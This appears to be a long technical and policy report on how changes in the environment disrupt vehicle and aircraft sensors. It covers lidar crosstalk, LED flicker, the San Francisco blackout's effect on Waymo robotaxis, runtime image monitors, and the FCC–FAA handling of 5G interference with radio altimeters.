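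These results are reassuring for that lidar, whose rotating prisms admit light from few directions at a time, but they are weaker evidence about a busy road. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six networks that combine cameras with lidar, using a standard set of driving recordings. It simulated 16 kinds of damage, including crosstalk affecting 3%, 7% or 12% of the lidar's pulses. On average across all 16, each network kept between 55% and 67% of its normal score. The network with the best normal score was not the most robust.

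Losing some camera images or some lidar echoes had little effect, but losing both at once substantially degraded performance. A second sensor therefore protects well against a change that affects only one sensor, but less well against conditions that affect both, such as a street with low sun and interference from other cars' lidars.

Deliberate attacks produce some of the same symptoms as ordinary interference. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests systems that combine cameras with radar by adding ghost targets to the radar data, removing real ones or changing their distance, while leaving the camera images untouched. An attacker can choose the most damaging moment and target. Ordinary interference is unintentional, but it can affect thousands of cars every day.

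### Lasers that damage camera chips

Lidar can also permanently damage a camera. Safety rules limit the laser's power to protect human eyes. Lidars that use a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres can have stronger lasers because the front of the eye absorbs most of that light before it reaches the retina. But a camera's lens may focus the beam onto a few pixels and damage them.

In January 2019, a visitor to the CES technology show in Las Vegas photographed a car carrying an AEye lidar and later found the same bright spots in every picture, the news site Ars Technica reported. AEye responded that cameras are far more sensitive to lasers than eyes are. Volvo has since warned people not to point cameras directly at the lidar on its EX90.

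These cases involve consumer cameras, which people may hold close to the lidar or zoom in on it with. A driving camera usually has a wide-angle lens and passes the laser quickly, so the risk is probably lower, except perhaps in a long traffic queue. Unlike the other problems in this section, this damage changes the sensor itself. A mechanic can find the damaged pixels by photographing a plain wall with the camera.

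### Lamps that look dark to a camera

A camera can also miss a lamp that is working normally. Manufacturers often dim LEDs by switching them on and off faster than people can see. The camera collects light only briefly for each picture, and in bright sunshine the exposure may be so short that it falls entirely between two pulses.

Suppose a traffic signal is on for 1.1 milliseconds in every 11.1, and the camera's exposure lasts 1 millisecond. The camera catches some light if its exposure starts during the pulse or up to 1 millisecond before it, a window of 2.1 milliseconds. If exposures start at random moments, the lamp appears completely dark in a share of frames equal to

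$$1 - \frac{1.1 + 1}{11.1} \approx 0.81$$

So the camera records no light from the lamp in about 81% of frames. In most of the others it records only part of a pulse, and the lamp looks dim. An exposure of 10 milliseconds or more would always include some light, which is why flicker causes more trouble at noon than at night, when exposures are longer.

A few more frames would not solve the problem, because each frame catches the lamp at almost the same point in its cycle as the one before. A camera taking 30 frames a second takes one every 33.33 milliseconds, and three cycles of this lamp last 33.3 milliseconds. The lamp can therefore stay dark for 270 frames, or nine seconds, and then appear for about two seconds. The chance of ten dark frames in a row is about 78%, compared with about 12% if each frame were independent.

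At 50 km/h a car travels 125 metres in nine seconds. The check for unlit traffic signals described earlier, which waits for two seconds without a lit lamp, would wrongly classify this signal as having lost power. A system that misclassified a red signal as unlit and treated the junction as an all-way stop might stop correctly but then drive on into crossing traffic.

Camera makers can lengthen the exposure while reducing the chip's sensitivity, or combine several exposures of different lengths. Attackers can exploit the second technique. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes pulsed light aimed at a driver-assistance camera that combines exposures. In a trial with a pedestrian, the light caused glare and a dark band across the road, and made the area around the person about four times as bright. Street lamps also pulse, but they are not meant to disrupt cameras. Their manufacturers could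 publish the timing of the pulses, or road authorities could specify a faster pulse when buying lamps.

Flashing lights on emergency vehicles disturb cameras in a different way, by scattering bright light inside the lens. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a parked car through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with police-style lights off and 15 with them on. They ran the video through widely used neural networks trained on ordinary photographs. The networks identified the car with a confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but the confidence of three of them repeatedly dropped below 0.4 when the lights were flashing. A system that ignores detections below a set confidence would miss the car in some frames.

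The team did the work because Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented crashes. They did not have Tesla's software, so they cannot say that flashing lights caused any of those crashes. Investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told the team it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency lights.

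Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its programme for reporting security flaws. That limit is reasonable for a security programme, but a fire engine with its lights on is not an adversarial modification. Such lights were on the roads long before driving cameras, so camera makers can test their products against them.

### Unlit signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. At one point, 130,000 electricity customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco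 Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, attributes the delays to requests for remote confirmation rather than to a failure to recognise unlit signals. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

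A small shortage of staff is enough to cause such a queue. If cars send 60 requests a minute and workers answer 50, then 300 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the newest will wait six minutes. Waiting cars also block others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were stuck behind other robotaxis, so remote workers might have needed to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car separately would follow that order only by chance.

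Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. Its account is plausible, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, because it gives the number of signals crossed without saying how many cars stalled or how long they waited.

The company paused its service during the blackout, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began updating the whole fleet to give the cars information about regional power cuts and make them cross unlit junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and extend its training for police and fire crews.

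The software change should shorten the queue, because fewer cars will request help. But it also removes some human checks on the days when junctions are most confusing. Waymo says police had to direct traffic by hand at some of them, and a car that applies the four-way-stop rule without requesting help must still detect an officer signalling it to stop.

California regulators responded within days. The Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, said it was looking into the stalled cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, discussed emergency planning with Waymo and other companies. The regulators asked more about how a fleet responds in an emergency than about what its cameras can see, which was the right emphasis if Waymo's explanation is correct.

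The electricity company could not have announced a fire in advance, but it could report the affected area soon afterwards. The cars detected that the signals were out, so the error was not silent. The weak point was the procedure that followed.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who changed the surroundings | Was it lawful? | Could they have given notice? | Did the sensor fail silently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
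| Aircraft altimeters and 5G | Mobile carriers | Yes | Yes, years ahead | Possible: bench tests produced wrong heights as well as missing ones, but no case in service is confirmed |
| GPS and Ligado | Ligado, if it had built its ground network | Yes, under the 2020 licence | Yes, and GPS users knew for years | Unknown in service; small position errors could escape notice |
| Satellite navigation jamming | Mostly military forces | Disputed | Before exercises, but rarely in a conflict | Usually not, because the receiver reports a loss |
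| Satellite navigation spoofing | Mostly military forces | Disputed | Before exercises, but rarely in a conflict | Yes, and the effects can last for hours |
| Car radar interference | Other drivers and their cars' makers | Yes | Not car by car, though makers could agree on waveforms | Yes, as ghosts or missed objects, but the radar can measure the extra noise |
| Lidar crosstalk | Users of other lidars | Yes | Only within a coordinated fleet | Yes, because stray points can look like real objects |
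| Lidar damage to cameras | Users of powerful lidars | Yes, within eye-safety limits | Yes, through makers' warnings | At first, perhaps, but a simple test finds the damage |
| Pulsed LED signals | Lamp makers and road authorities | Yes | Yes, because they know the timing | Yes, a lit lamp appears to be off |
| Emergency vehicle lights | Nobody recently; the lights came before the cameras | Yes | Types of light are known, but not where they will appear | Yes, a detector can lose the vehicle |
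| San Francisco power cut | Nobody on purpose; a substation caught fire | An accident | Not beforehand, only once it began | No, the cars recognised unlit signals and the backlog came later |

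## Who can notice the change in time

Many of these sensors can be wrong without giving a warning, so somebody has to compare their readings with other information. An aircraft has its other instruments, an airline has the records of its whole fleet, a mobile carrier has its construction plans, and the regulator receives reports from all of them. The carrier can know about a new mast months before the first affected landing, while the aircraft may have only seconds to detect a wrong reading.

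### Checks on board

An altimeter's self-test typically passes a signal through a delay of known length and checks that the altimeter gives the matching height. This can reveal a broken circuit, but a crew that runs the test at the departure gate learns nothing about interference from a mast near the destination.

A second altimeter gives a reading to compare with the first. According to the FAA's *Radio Altimeters and 5G C-Band Deployment* (2022), about 7,500 US transport aeroplanes have two or three altimeters, while roughly 6,000 helicopters and 17,000 small aeroplanes have one. About three quarters of these aircraft therefore have no second reading, and they are in the groups that caused most concern in bench tests.

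An aircraft with three altimeters can take a vote and ignore the one that disagrees. This works well against faults that arise separately. Suppose each altimeter gives a wrong height on one landing in 10,000 and the faults are independent. The chance that at least two are wrong on the same landing is about

$$3p^2 = 3 \times (10^{-4})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-8}$$

or three landings in 100 million. Now suppose that one in ten of those faults comes from an outside signal that disturbs all three altimeters. All three will then be wrong together on one landing in 100,000, which is more than 300 times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a fourth altimeter of the same type would not prevent it.

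Altimeters that fail together may still disagree, because their antennas are in slightly different places. The crew then knows that something is wrong but not which height to trust. Voting does the most harm when two disturbed altimeters agree and outvote a correct one. The FAA's 2026 rule requires every altimeter on an aircraft to meet the interference mask while the aircraft's other altimeters are transmitting, rather than relying on voting.

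A different kind of sensor helps if the same interference does not affect it. A pressure altimeter derives height from air pressure, which a 5G mast does not change. *NASA Reports Show Possible 5G Interference Issues*, from the aviation news service AIN, describes a departure from Portland, Oregon, during which the crew heard a radio height of 1,000 feet while climbing through 2,300. At 11,600 feet they heard "ten", and the autothrottle disconnected. A comparison with air pressure and a terrain map would have exposed the second error at once. This comparison would be too coarse for the last moments of a landing, because a pressure altimeter can be off by tens of feet.

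*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes a similar backup for a system that uses lidar to work out its position. In one test in dense smoke, the estimated position drifted far from the true one, and a learned detector triggered a switch to radar, whose longer waves pass through smoke more easily. In another test, the lidar data stopped updating, and a simple check on the data's age triggered the switch. Either check could trigger the switch by itself. A camera would have been a poor backup because smoke blocks its view too.

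A device that detects bad data may be unable to determine whether the sensor or its surroundings caused the problem. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in cameras, lidars and radars, includes both failure to suppress outside radio interference and internal problems such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. A vehicle can slow down without identifying the cause, but somebody has to find it before the next vehicle arrives.

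### How a monitor scores an unfamiliar image

A neural network may have no second sensor that measures the same thing. Engineers can instead check whether each input resembles the training data, a method called out-of-distribution detection. A monitor scores each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple example monitor for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The monitor measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. They derived the usual range of each property from 6,410 synthetic training images of 22 runways. The monitor rejects a new picture if any property falls outside its range.

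The threshold determines how many normal images the monitor rejects. If each range leaves out the most extreme 1% of normal images, the monitor will reject between 1% and 4% of them, depending on how much the four groups overlap. At ten images a second, an approach lasting 100 seconds could produce up to 40 false alarms. A practical system would have to wait for the alarm to persist, which would delay the warning.

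To test their monitors, Dario and colleagues altered 2,212 images of other runways with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. They left the aircraft's recorded position and attitude unchanged, so a separate monitor that checks only whether the aircraft is on a permitted approach could not detect the alterations.

A network may cope with fog it never saw in training and then miss a runway on a clear day. Because spotting unusual pictures is not the same as spotting errors, Dario and colleagues add a third monitor, which looks for signs of error inside the network. They judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches, how many it misses, and how many correct answers it rejects. If a contractor moved a lane line by half a metre, the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges would hardly change, so their simple image monitor would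 probably accept the picture.

Other recent tests also rely largely on artificial damage. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tests a monitor on everyday photographs with synthetic corruptions that differ from those used in training. It measures success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

AUROC can make a monitor seem more useful than it would be in service. If the scores of clean and damaged images follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 that catches 90% of damaged images also rejects about 15% of clean ones. Catching 90% while rejecting only 0.1% of clean images would require an AUROC of about 0.999.

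*TRIM* (2026) is more informative on this point because it reports false alarms at a range of detection rates. Its monitor checks inside a lidar detector, over several frames, for signs that the detector is missing an object. In a test on standard driving recordings, it worked better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one frame.

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tested a simulated driving system on sensor faults more severe than those in its training. According to the paper, such tests "do not establish general real-world out-of-distribution detection". Detection and false-alarm rates from simulated fog or noise are therefore a weak guide to how often a monitor would catch a real change to a street.

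Some changes are too small to see in any one picture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for monitoring that detects shifts across many inputs as well as single unusual inputs. Suppose new street lighting changes the average brightness at a junction by a fifth of the normal variation between pictures. The average of 400 independent pictures varies only a twentieth as much as a single picture, so the change is four times the remaining variation and easy to detect. A single car might need a year to collect those pictures, but a fleet could do it in a day.

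### The landing at Sarasota

An airline has the same advantage over a single crew, if it sorts its records usefully. AIN quotes a pilot who was landing at Sarasota, Florida, in good visibility. At about 200 feet, the head-up display, a transparent panel that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight, shimmered, blinked and filled with warnings until it was hard to see through. At roughly 150 feet, judging by the view outside, the pilot heard the automatic voice count down "50, 40", as if the plane were about to touch down. The first officer said "That's not right" but saw no other sign of trouble. The pilot ignored the display and landed normally.

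The pilot and another captain understood that 5G was not yet on, so they logged the event as an equipment failure. Mechanics found no fault, and the next flight went normally after a delay of about an hour. But the mechanics mentioned several similar reports from different aircraft that week. The pilot suggested that they "begin tracking these odd events by airport as well as aircraft".

The countdown was about 100 feet too low, which is consistent with a wrong radio height but does not show what caused it. The pilot thought it might have been unannounced 5G testing, other interference, a software problem or a broken part. In low cloud, the pilot would probably have had to abandon the landing.

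The suggestion was a good one whatever the cause. A faulty part travels with the aircraft, so the trouble tends to return at other airports, while a mast stays in one place and can disturb many aircraft, each perhaps only once. When an airline sorts its records by aircraft, each disturbance from a mast looks like an isolated glitch that mechanics cannot reproduce, but sorting by airport groups these events together.

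The number of landings also matters when comparing airports' complaint counts. Business Insider, citing another outlet's analysis, reported that Phoenix had the most complaints of possible interference, with six. Phoenix is a busy airport, so that count alone is weak evidence of a problem there.

Airlines can look for interference in flight recordings without depending on pilots' reports. Flight recorders commonly store the radio height, and a column in Aviation Week proposed comparing those recordings with the locations of masts. Under a rule meant to protect pilots, airlines' data programmes remove the date, time and place from recordings, typically within a week, so an analyst would have to search before those details are removed. NASA's published reports omit much of the information about aircraft and avionics types. An analyst would need both the place and the altimeter model to connect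 a mast with the equipment it disturbs.

Reporting also takes a crew's attention. On the Portland flight, one pilot was busy sending a report to the airline and missed a checklist and the routine resetting of the pressure altimeters. The aircraft levelled off about 300 feet too low. The FAA's *Risk of Potential Adverse Effects on Radio Altimeters* (2022) asks pilots to tell air traffic control as soon as practical and to send the detailed report after the flight. This gives later crews an early warning without much paperwork in the air.

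### What the carriers could tell the FAA

The Sarasota crew knew only roughly when 5G would start, while the carriers knew which masts were on. AT&T and Verizon began sharing their site locations and antenna characteristics in late 2021, according to the FAA's *Radio Altimeters and 5G C-Band Deployment in the United States* (2022). They then delayed the launch by two weeks, to 19 January 2022, while the agency reviewed the location and power of transmitters in all 46 launch markets.

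The FAA used the data to decide which airports needed notices restricting low-visibility landings. It then compared the expected signals with altimeter makers' test results before approving an aircraft and its altimeter for an airport.

On 5 January, none of the 88 most affected airports would have been available for low-visibility landings. By the 16th, the FAA had approved two altimeter models, which covered about 45% of the US commercial fleet and opened runways at as many as 48 of those airports. By the 20th, it had approved 13 models and 78% of the fleet, and a week later about 90%.

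The carriers benefited too, because more exact mast locations let the FAA shrink the areas around airports where they were holding back 5G, so they could switch on more masts. AT&T and Verizon also helped the agency plan flights that measured their signals in the air. The FAA found signal levels above what unmodified altimeters could tolerate and gave the carriers its raw data. The flights did not test whether any altimeter malfunctioned.

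The system became harder to run as the network grew. The FAA was assessing 5,000 to 8,000 new antennas a month in 2022.

| Notices in force | 19 January 2022 | 1 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of airspace | 54 | 120 |
| Airports and heliports | 1,289 | 2,747 |
| Instrument approaches | 257 | 510 |
| Total | 1,600 | 3,377 |

Nineteen more licence holders were due to join, and the FAA said the process of notices and approvals would be "untenable" after July 2023. It moved to a common tolerance requirement for altimeters instead. Advance notice had allowed time for that change.

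Road authorities can give similar notice to driverless fleets. In the United States, they can use a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, to publish where roadworks are, when they start and end, and which lanes are closed. A fleet can use this data to avoid a street before any vehicle reaches the roadworks. But contractors start late or change the layout, so vehicles still have to check that the street matches the data.

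An engineer cannot work out from such data how a neural network will read the temporary markings. The authority could help more by letting fleet operators film the finished junction before it opens.

An official message to stay away, such as the one California's rules let emergency officials send to driverless fleets, removes the need to predict what the camera will do, because the vehicles leave the area. But an official has to recognise the trouble before sending the message, so it suits a fire or a blackout better than new road paint.

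### Reports and radio monitoring

The regulator can combine reports from different airlines, each of which may have seen only one event. The FAA began tracking altimeter reports on the day the network launched. Its reviewers compare each pilot's description with maintenance records and look for patterns by aircraft and by airport, much as the Sarasota pilot suggested.

By August 2025, the FAA had ruled out other likely causes in 118 cases of altimeter faults. It says these cases show that wireless signals disrupt altimeters "as predicted". That claim is too strong, because altimeter faults often go unexplained. A cluster of faults at one airport that disappeared when a carrier reduced a mast's power would be much better evidence.

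Aviation Spectrum Resources, the US airlines' radio spectrum company, asked the FAA to continue tracking reports after the deadlines for new altimeters. In its 2026 rule, the FAA says it plans to do so to ensure a safe transition. Tracking is worthwhile even if every new altimeter passes its test, because reports from aircraft in service could reveal a faulty base station or an error in the FAA's assumptions.

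Radio monitoring could detect some changes before a pilot reports them. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026) found that the FAA had no defined capability to detect all spectrum-related threats in real time. The agency generally investigated incidents after someone reported them. The FAA is now looking for a network of sensors that could detect and locate interference across US-controlled airspace, according to Ryan's *FAA Explores New Interference Detection System* (2026). The agency has not announced a deployment schedule, and its notice does not specify exactly who would receive the alerts.

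Such a network should be most useful against jamming and spoofing, where the signal itself is suspicious. A lawful 5G signal looks normal to a monitoring station. To recognise a danger to altimeters, the network would have to compare the signal with the carrier's limits and with what altimeters on nearby aircraft can tolerate. A station on the ground might also receive much less power than an aircraft level with the antenna.

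### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when interference is rare. In an illustrative example, an airline makes 100,000 landings, and interference affects ten of them. Its monitor detects 90% of the affected landings and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others:

$$10 \times 0.9 = 9 \quad\text{and}\quad 99{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 100$$

The airline gets nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. The monitor also misses one affected landing. If crews abandoned the landing at every alarm, they would make about 11 unnecessary go-arounds for every useful one. That might be acceptable in thick fog, when a wrong height could cause a crash. In clear weather, crews might soon stop trusting the monitor. In its bulletin, the FAA asks airlines to consider such a loss of trust when they write procedures.

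Alarms are much more useful when sorted by airport. Suppose the landings are spread evenly over 100 airports and all ten affected landings are at the same one. That airport will have about ten alarms, nine of them real, while the others will average one false alarm each. Ten alarms at one airport would almost never happen by chance, so they are much stronger evidence than a single alarm.

The airline would need to wait for several of the ten, but not all of them. If false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 airports will have six or more is about 6%, and the chance of seven or more is under 1%. If a carrier has announced a new mast near one airport, the airline can watch that airport. Four or more false alarms would occur there by chance less than 2% of the time, so the airline could reasonably start investigating after the fourth alarm instead of the seventh.

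## Who decides when regulators' powers are split

Suppose an airline traces its cluster of alarms to one mast. It can report the mast to the FAA, but the FAA cannot order the wireless carrier to reduce the mast's power. The FCC can give that order, but it does not decide which altimeter an aircraft carries or whether the aircraft may land in fog. The best remedy may involve both the mast and the altimeter, and no single US agency controls both.

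### What each agency can order

The FCC gets its authority from the Communications Act of 1934. In its July 2026 order, the FCC relies on sections of that law that let it assign frequency bands to particular uses, make rules to prevent interference between stations, and attach conditions to licences. It uses this authority to limit a base station's power, height and unwanted emissions.

A different part of federal law requires the FAA to promote safe flight by setting rules for civil aircraft and the people who operate them. The FAA can require airlines to fit a better altimeter, prohibit a type of landing or ground a fleet.

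NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, assigns frequencies to federal users, such as the armed forces, and presents the executive branch's views to the FCC when commercial plans affect those users. The FAA therefore usually sends its objections to a spectrum auction through NTIA, which can argue before the FCC but has no vote there.

This division of powers is why the interference tolerance mask includes the 6 dB safety margin, which airlines and pilots wanted stated separately. The FAA declined because "regulating the interference environment is outside of FAA's authority". That reading of the law is hard to fault, but it means an engineer at a wireless carrier has to work out from two agencies' documents how much of an altimeter's tolerance is spare.

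The split also partly explains why the FAA's calculation was pessimistic. The FCC's order does not restrict transmissions above the horizon, under flight paths or near airports. The FAA cannot add such restrictions, so it had to assume that a carrier might build the most disruptive mast the order allows.

### Warnings before the first auction

The FAA's *5G and Aviation Safety* dates the first joint warnings from the agency and the aviation industry to 2015. The international proposal it describes covered mobile use only up to 3.7 GHz, below the frequencies later in dispute. In 2018 Boeing raised concerns about those frequencies and proposed a solution. ICAO said that any new use of spectrum near the altimeters' band should depend on studies of altimeters.

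The FCC published its Lower C-band order in March 2020, which included the 220 MHz gap it considered sufficient. On 26 May, aerospace groups petitioned the FCC to reconsider and asked for "limitations on technical parameters" of the new transmissions. Such a petition does not suspend an order, and the FCC went ahead with the auction. It did not rule on the petition for six years.

Shortly before bidding opened on 8 December 2020, the FAA sent NTIA a letter asking for a postponement so that the two industries could work on a solution. The FAA says NTIA "failed to put the 2020 letter into the FCC's docket". The FAA was a party to the dispute, so "failed" is not a neutral word, but the result was that the FCC was acting on a record that lacked a formal objection from the government's own aviation safety regulator.

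The letter might not have changed the outcome, since the FCC already knew the technical argument from the petition and from aviation groups. But a request from the safety regulator would have been harder to set aside, and it would have arrived before anyone had paid for the spectrum. The auction raised about $81 billion. After that, every proposal for a delay or a lower power limit meant restricting companies' use of spectrum they had just bought.

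### From emergency orders to voluntary commitments

The FAA could not stop the transmissions, so it restricted the aircraft. On 7 December 2021 it issued two airworthiness directives, one for aeroplanes and one for helicopters, prohibiting certain operations that depend on altimeter data wherever the agency announced a risk of 5G interference.

AT&T and Verizon had already delayed their launch by a month, to 5 January 2022. On 3 January they agreed to wait another two weeks. On 7 January the FAA listed 50 airports around which the carriers would switch off transmitters or make other adjustments for six months. It chose the airports based on traffic, location and number of low-visibility days.

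The extra time did not reassure every airline. On 18 January, the day before the launch, the mobile carriers agreed to leave more masts near runways switched off, but Emirates had already suspended flights to nine US cities, and Japan's two largest airlines had cancelled some services that used Boeing 777s. Most of these flights resumed within days. The airlines acted because nobody could yet assure them that the aircraft were safe to use at those airports, not because of any confirmed altimeter failure.

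The carriers later extended their limits to July 2023 so that airlines could fit filters or new altimeters. As that date approached, more than 85% of the US airline fleet had suitable equipment, but only about 66% of the international fleet did. The US airlines finished by the end of September.

A longer arrangement began on 31 March 2023, when AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon sent the FCC a letter setting out what became known as the voluntary commitments. The remaining Lower C-band licensees later joined, bringing the total to 21 companies. They agreed to coordinate their power levels, limit the signal above the horizon, and keep unwanted emissions in the altimeters' band to no more than −48 dBm per megahertz. The FCC's legal limit was still −13 dBm per megahertz, which allows about 3,000 times as much power.

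Voluntary limits were quicker to arrange than a new rule, and they let the network grow while aircraft kept flying. But they were due to expire on 1 January 2028, and the parties could extend or reduce them by agreement. Boeing told the FAA that existing altimeters would be unprotected once the limits expired. The pilots' union wanted a performance requirement for altimeters instead of directives, restrictions and promises.

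The Competitive Carriers Association, a wireless group, also preferred a standard, but it objected to making carriers pay for the aviation industry's delay. The cost of the commitments to a carrier is hard to judge because no commenter gave the FAA specific information about it.

### A new agreement and a road-safety case

On 2 August 2022, the FCC and NTIA signed a new coordination agreement, replacing one from 2003. It provides for regular meetings between the heads of the two agencies and longer notice before either makes a decision that could affect the other's users. These measures address the kind of surprise that followed the 2020 auction. But the agreement does not give NTIA a veto, and NTIA still chooses which federal agencies' objections to press, so it could again decline to press objections like those in the FAA's letter.

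Ten days later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a similar conflict over road safety. In 1999 the FCC had set aside 75 MHz near 5.9 GHz for radios that let vehicles exchange their position and speed. These messages can alert a car to vehicles its cameras and radar cannot detect, but few cars ever carried the radios. In November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 MHz to Wi-Fi and similar unlicensed uses, over the Department of Transportation's objections.

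State highway officials and a transport technology association sued, relying partly on a 1998 law that required the FCC to consider the spectrum needs of such systems in consultation with the department. The court upheld the FCC's decision, ruling that the 1998 law had not taken away the FCC's power to reassign the band.

The 5.9 GHz case was about the loss of a band, while altimeters kept theirs but now have strong 5G signals in a nearby band. The ruling still shows that the FCC can consult a transport agency, disagree with it and win in court, so a duty to consult does not give the agency a veto.

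The FAA did better than the road-safety side without winning any lawsuit, probably because it could restrict flights on the day the network launched. The Department of Transportation could make no comparable threat, since hardly any drivers would have noticed if the car radios stopped working. The FCC also had a stronger case at 5.9 GHz, where most of the spectrum had gone unused for two decades.

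A regulator of driverless cars might have more influence, because it could suspend a fleet that people rely on. But a suspension would hurt the fleet's operator and passengers, and the outside actor might lose nothing. In 2022 the FAA's restrictions affected the wireless carriers because cancelled flights led to political pressure on them. A shopkeeper whose mirrored storefront confused the cars' sensors would face no such pressure.

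### The 2025 law and the paired rules

The FCC's general power to hold auctions lapsed in 2023. Congress restored it in a budget law signed on 4 July 2025, which also ordered the FCC to complete an auction of at least 100 MHz of the Upper C-band within two years. The law did not put one agency in charge of both masts and aircraft. When the FCC and the FAA issued their rules in July 2026, the FCC relied on its licensing powers and the FAA on its general authority over flight safety.

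The agencies made their rules compatible by writing them together. The FAA could not give a citation for the FCC's order in its own text because the two came out at the same time.

| Matter | What the FCC's order sets | How the FAA's rule depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | New transmissions from 31 December 2030 | Large airlines must have new altimeters by 30 December 2030 |
| Frequencies | 3,980–4,140 MHz, with an empty 20 MHz above | The FAA checks the main signal against the altimeter's tolerance at 4,140 MHz |
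| Power | At most 65 dBm per megahertz | This is the starting point for the adjacent-band calculation |
| Antenna height | At most 450 feet above ground | The FAA sets no tolerance requirement above 500 feet |
| Unwanted emissions in the altimeters' band | At most −46 dBm per megahertz at the transmitter's output, or −28.4 as radiated | The −28.4 figure is the starting point for the in-band calculation |

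Wilder (2026), in *FCC Sets Upper C-Band Auction as FAA Says Radar Altimeters Can Coexist*, wrote before the vote that carriers could start the new service in the 75 largest markets in December 2030 and in the rest from July 2031.

The FCC's new technical limits also take effect only at the end of 2030. Until then, the altimeters now in service depend on the voluntary commitments, which would have expired three years before that date. By 15 July 2026, the three largest carriers and 14 smaller licensees had told the FCC that they would extend their commitments.

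The FCC had proposed no limit on antenna height, but aviation and wireless groups jointly asked for a 450-foot limit in October 2025, and nobody opposed it. The FCC set this limit for the new frequencies only, so it does not stop a carrier from putting a Lower C-band antenna higher. The FAA's check of the terrain around existing masts is reassuring about today's network, but it cannot restrict new masts.

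The unwanted-emission limit took longer to settle. The FCC's two limits apply to the same leakage at different points, and a carrier may choose which to meet. The limit is −46 dBm before the signal reaches the antenna and −28.4 dBm in the direction where the antenna transmits most strongly. The second limit is higher because an antenna concentrates power, and the 17.6 dB difference is the greatest concentration that fits the FAA's analysis.

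The Joint Aviation Community wanted the FCC to limit what the antenna sends out, because nobody had validated how modern steerable antennas direct their unwanted emissions. Suppose an antenna concentrates these emissions by 23.6 dB. A station that just meets the limit of −46 dBm per megahertz will then radiate −22.4 dBm per megahertz, which is 6 dB more than the FAA assumed, and an altimeter that just passes its test will have no safety margin left. It would be better to measure whether real antennas do this than to assume an answer.

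CTIA proposed the choice of limits as a compromise on 18 June 2026, five weeks before the vote. Aviation groups asked for a single overriding limit on 13 July, but the FCC refused. The agency can still order a station to reduce its emissions further if they cause harmful interference, though somebody would first have to trace the interference to that station.

The FCC granted part of the petition that aerospace groups had filed in May 2020 by cutting the limit two-thousandfold, from −13 to −46 dBm per megahertz. Carriers had already kept to −48 since 2023, and the FCC expects the new limit to have no practical effect on existing networks. The rule is still useful because it covers future radios and does not expire.

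The FCC left the limit for phones and other user devices at −13 dBm per megahertz, although aviation groups had asked for −30. The rules therefore allow a phone with a simple antenna to put about 35 times as much power into the altimeters' band as a base station's strongest beam. Phones usually transmit well below their maximum power, and the FCC's frequency table does not allow mobile use of the new band from aircraft in flight. But passengers forget to switch their phones off, and RTCA's 2020 assessment found the largest excess of unwanted emissions for small aircraft with phones on board. The FAA's published calculation covers only base stations.

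The FCC also raised the power limit for user devices from one watt to two, mainly to help home broadband equipment. Carriers had wanted four watts.

Both rules apply only in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. CTIA is encouraging the FCC to license the C-band outside that area as well, where the FAA does not require new altimeters. If the FCC agreed without a matching FAA rule, pilots in Alaska could face the problem that the rest of the country had in 2022.

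### Smaller aircraft until October 2034

More than two thirds of the 43,562 affected aircraft have until 31 October 2034 to comply, three years and ten months after the new transmissions may begin. They include business jets, helicopters and the minority of private aircraft that carry a radio altimeter. The voluntary commitments will lapse when the new service begins, so old altimeters may be exposed to stronger signals from the Lower C-band as well.

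The aircraft maker Embraer suggested that carriers keep their commitments until the final deadline. The FAA supported extending them only until the first deadline, and it plans to restrict the aircraft in the years between the two.

From 31 December 2030, aeroplanes without new altimeters may not use automatic landing or the approaches designed for the lowest visibility. Few operators not covered by the first deadline have permission for such approaches, so the FAA expects little disruption. Helicopters without new altimeters may not use hover or search-and-rescue autopilot modes, or take-off and landing procedures that require altimeter data. Pilots will need an exemption to fly with night-vision goggles, because the rules normally require a working altimeter for those flights. The agency also plans to renew its orders for aeroplane models whose automatic systems could react dangerously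 to a false height reading.

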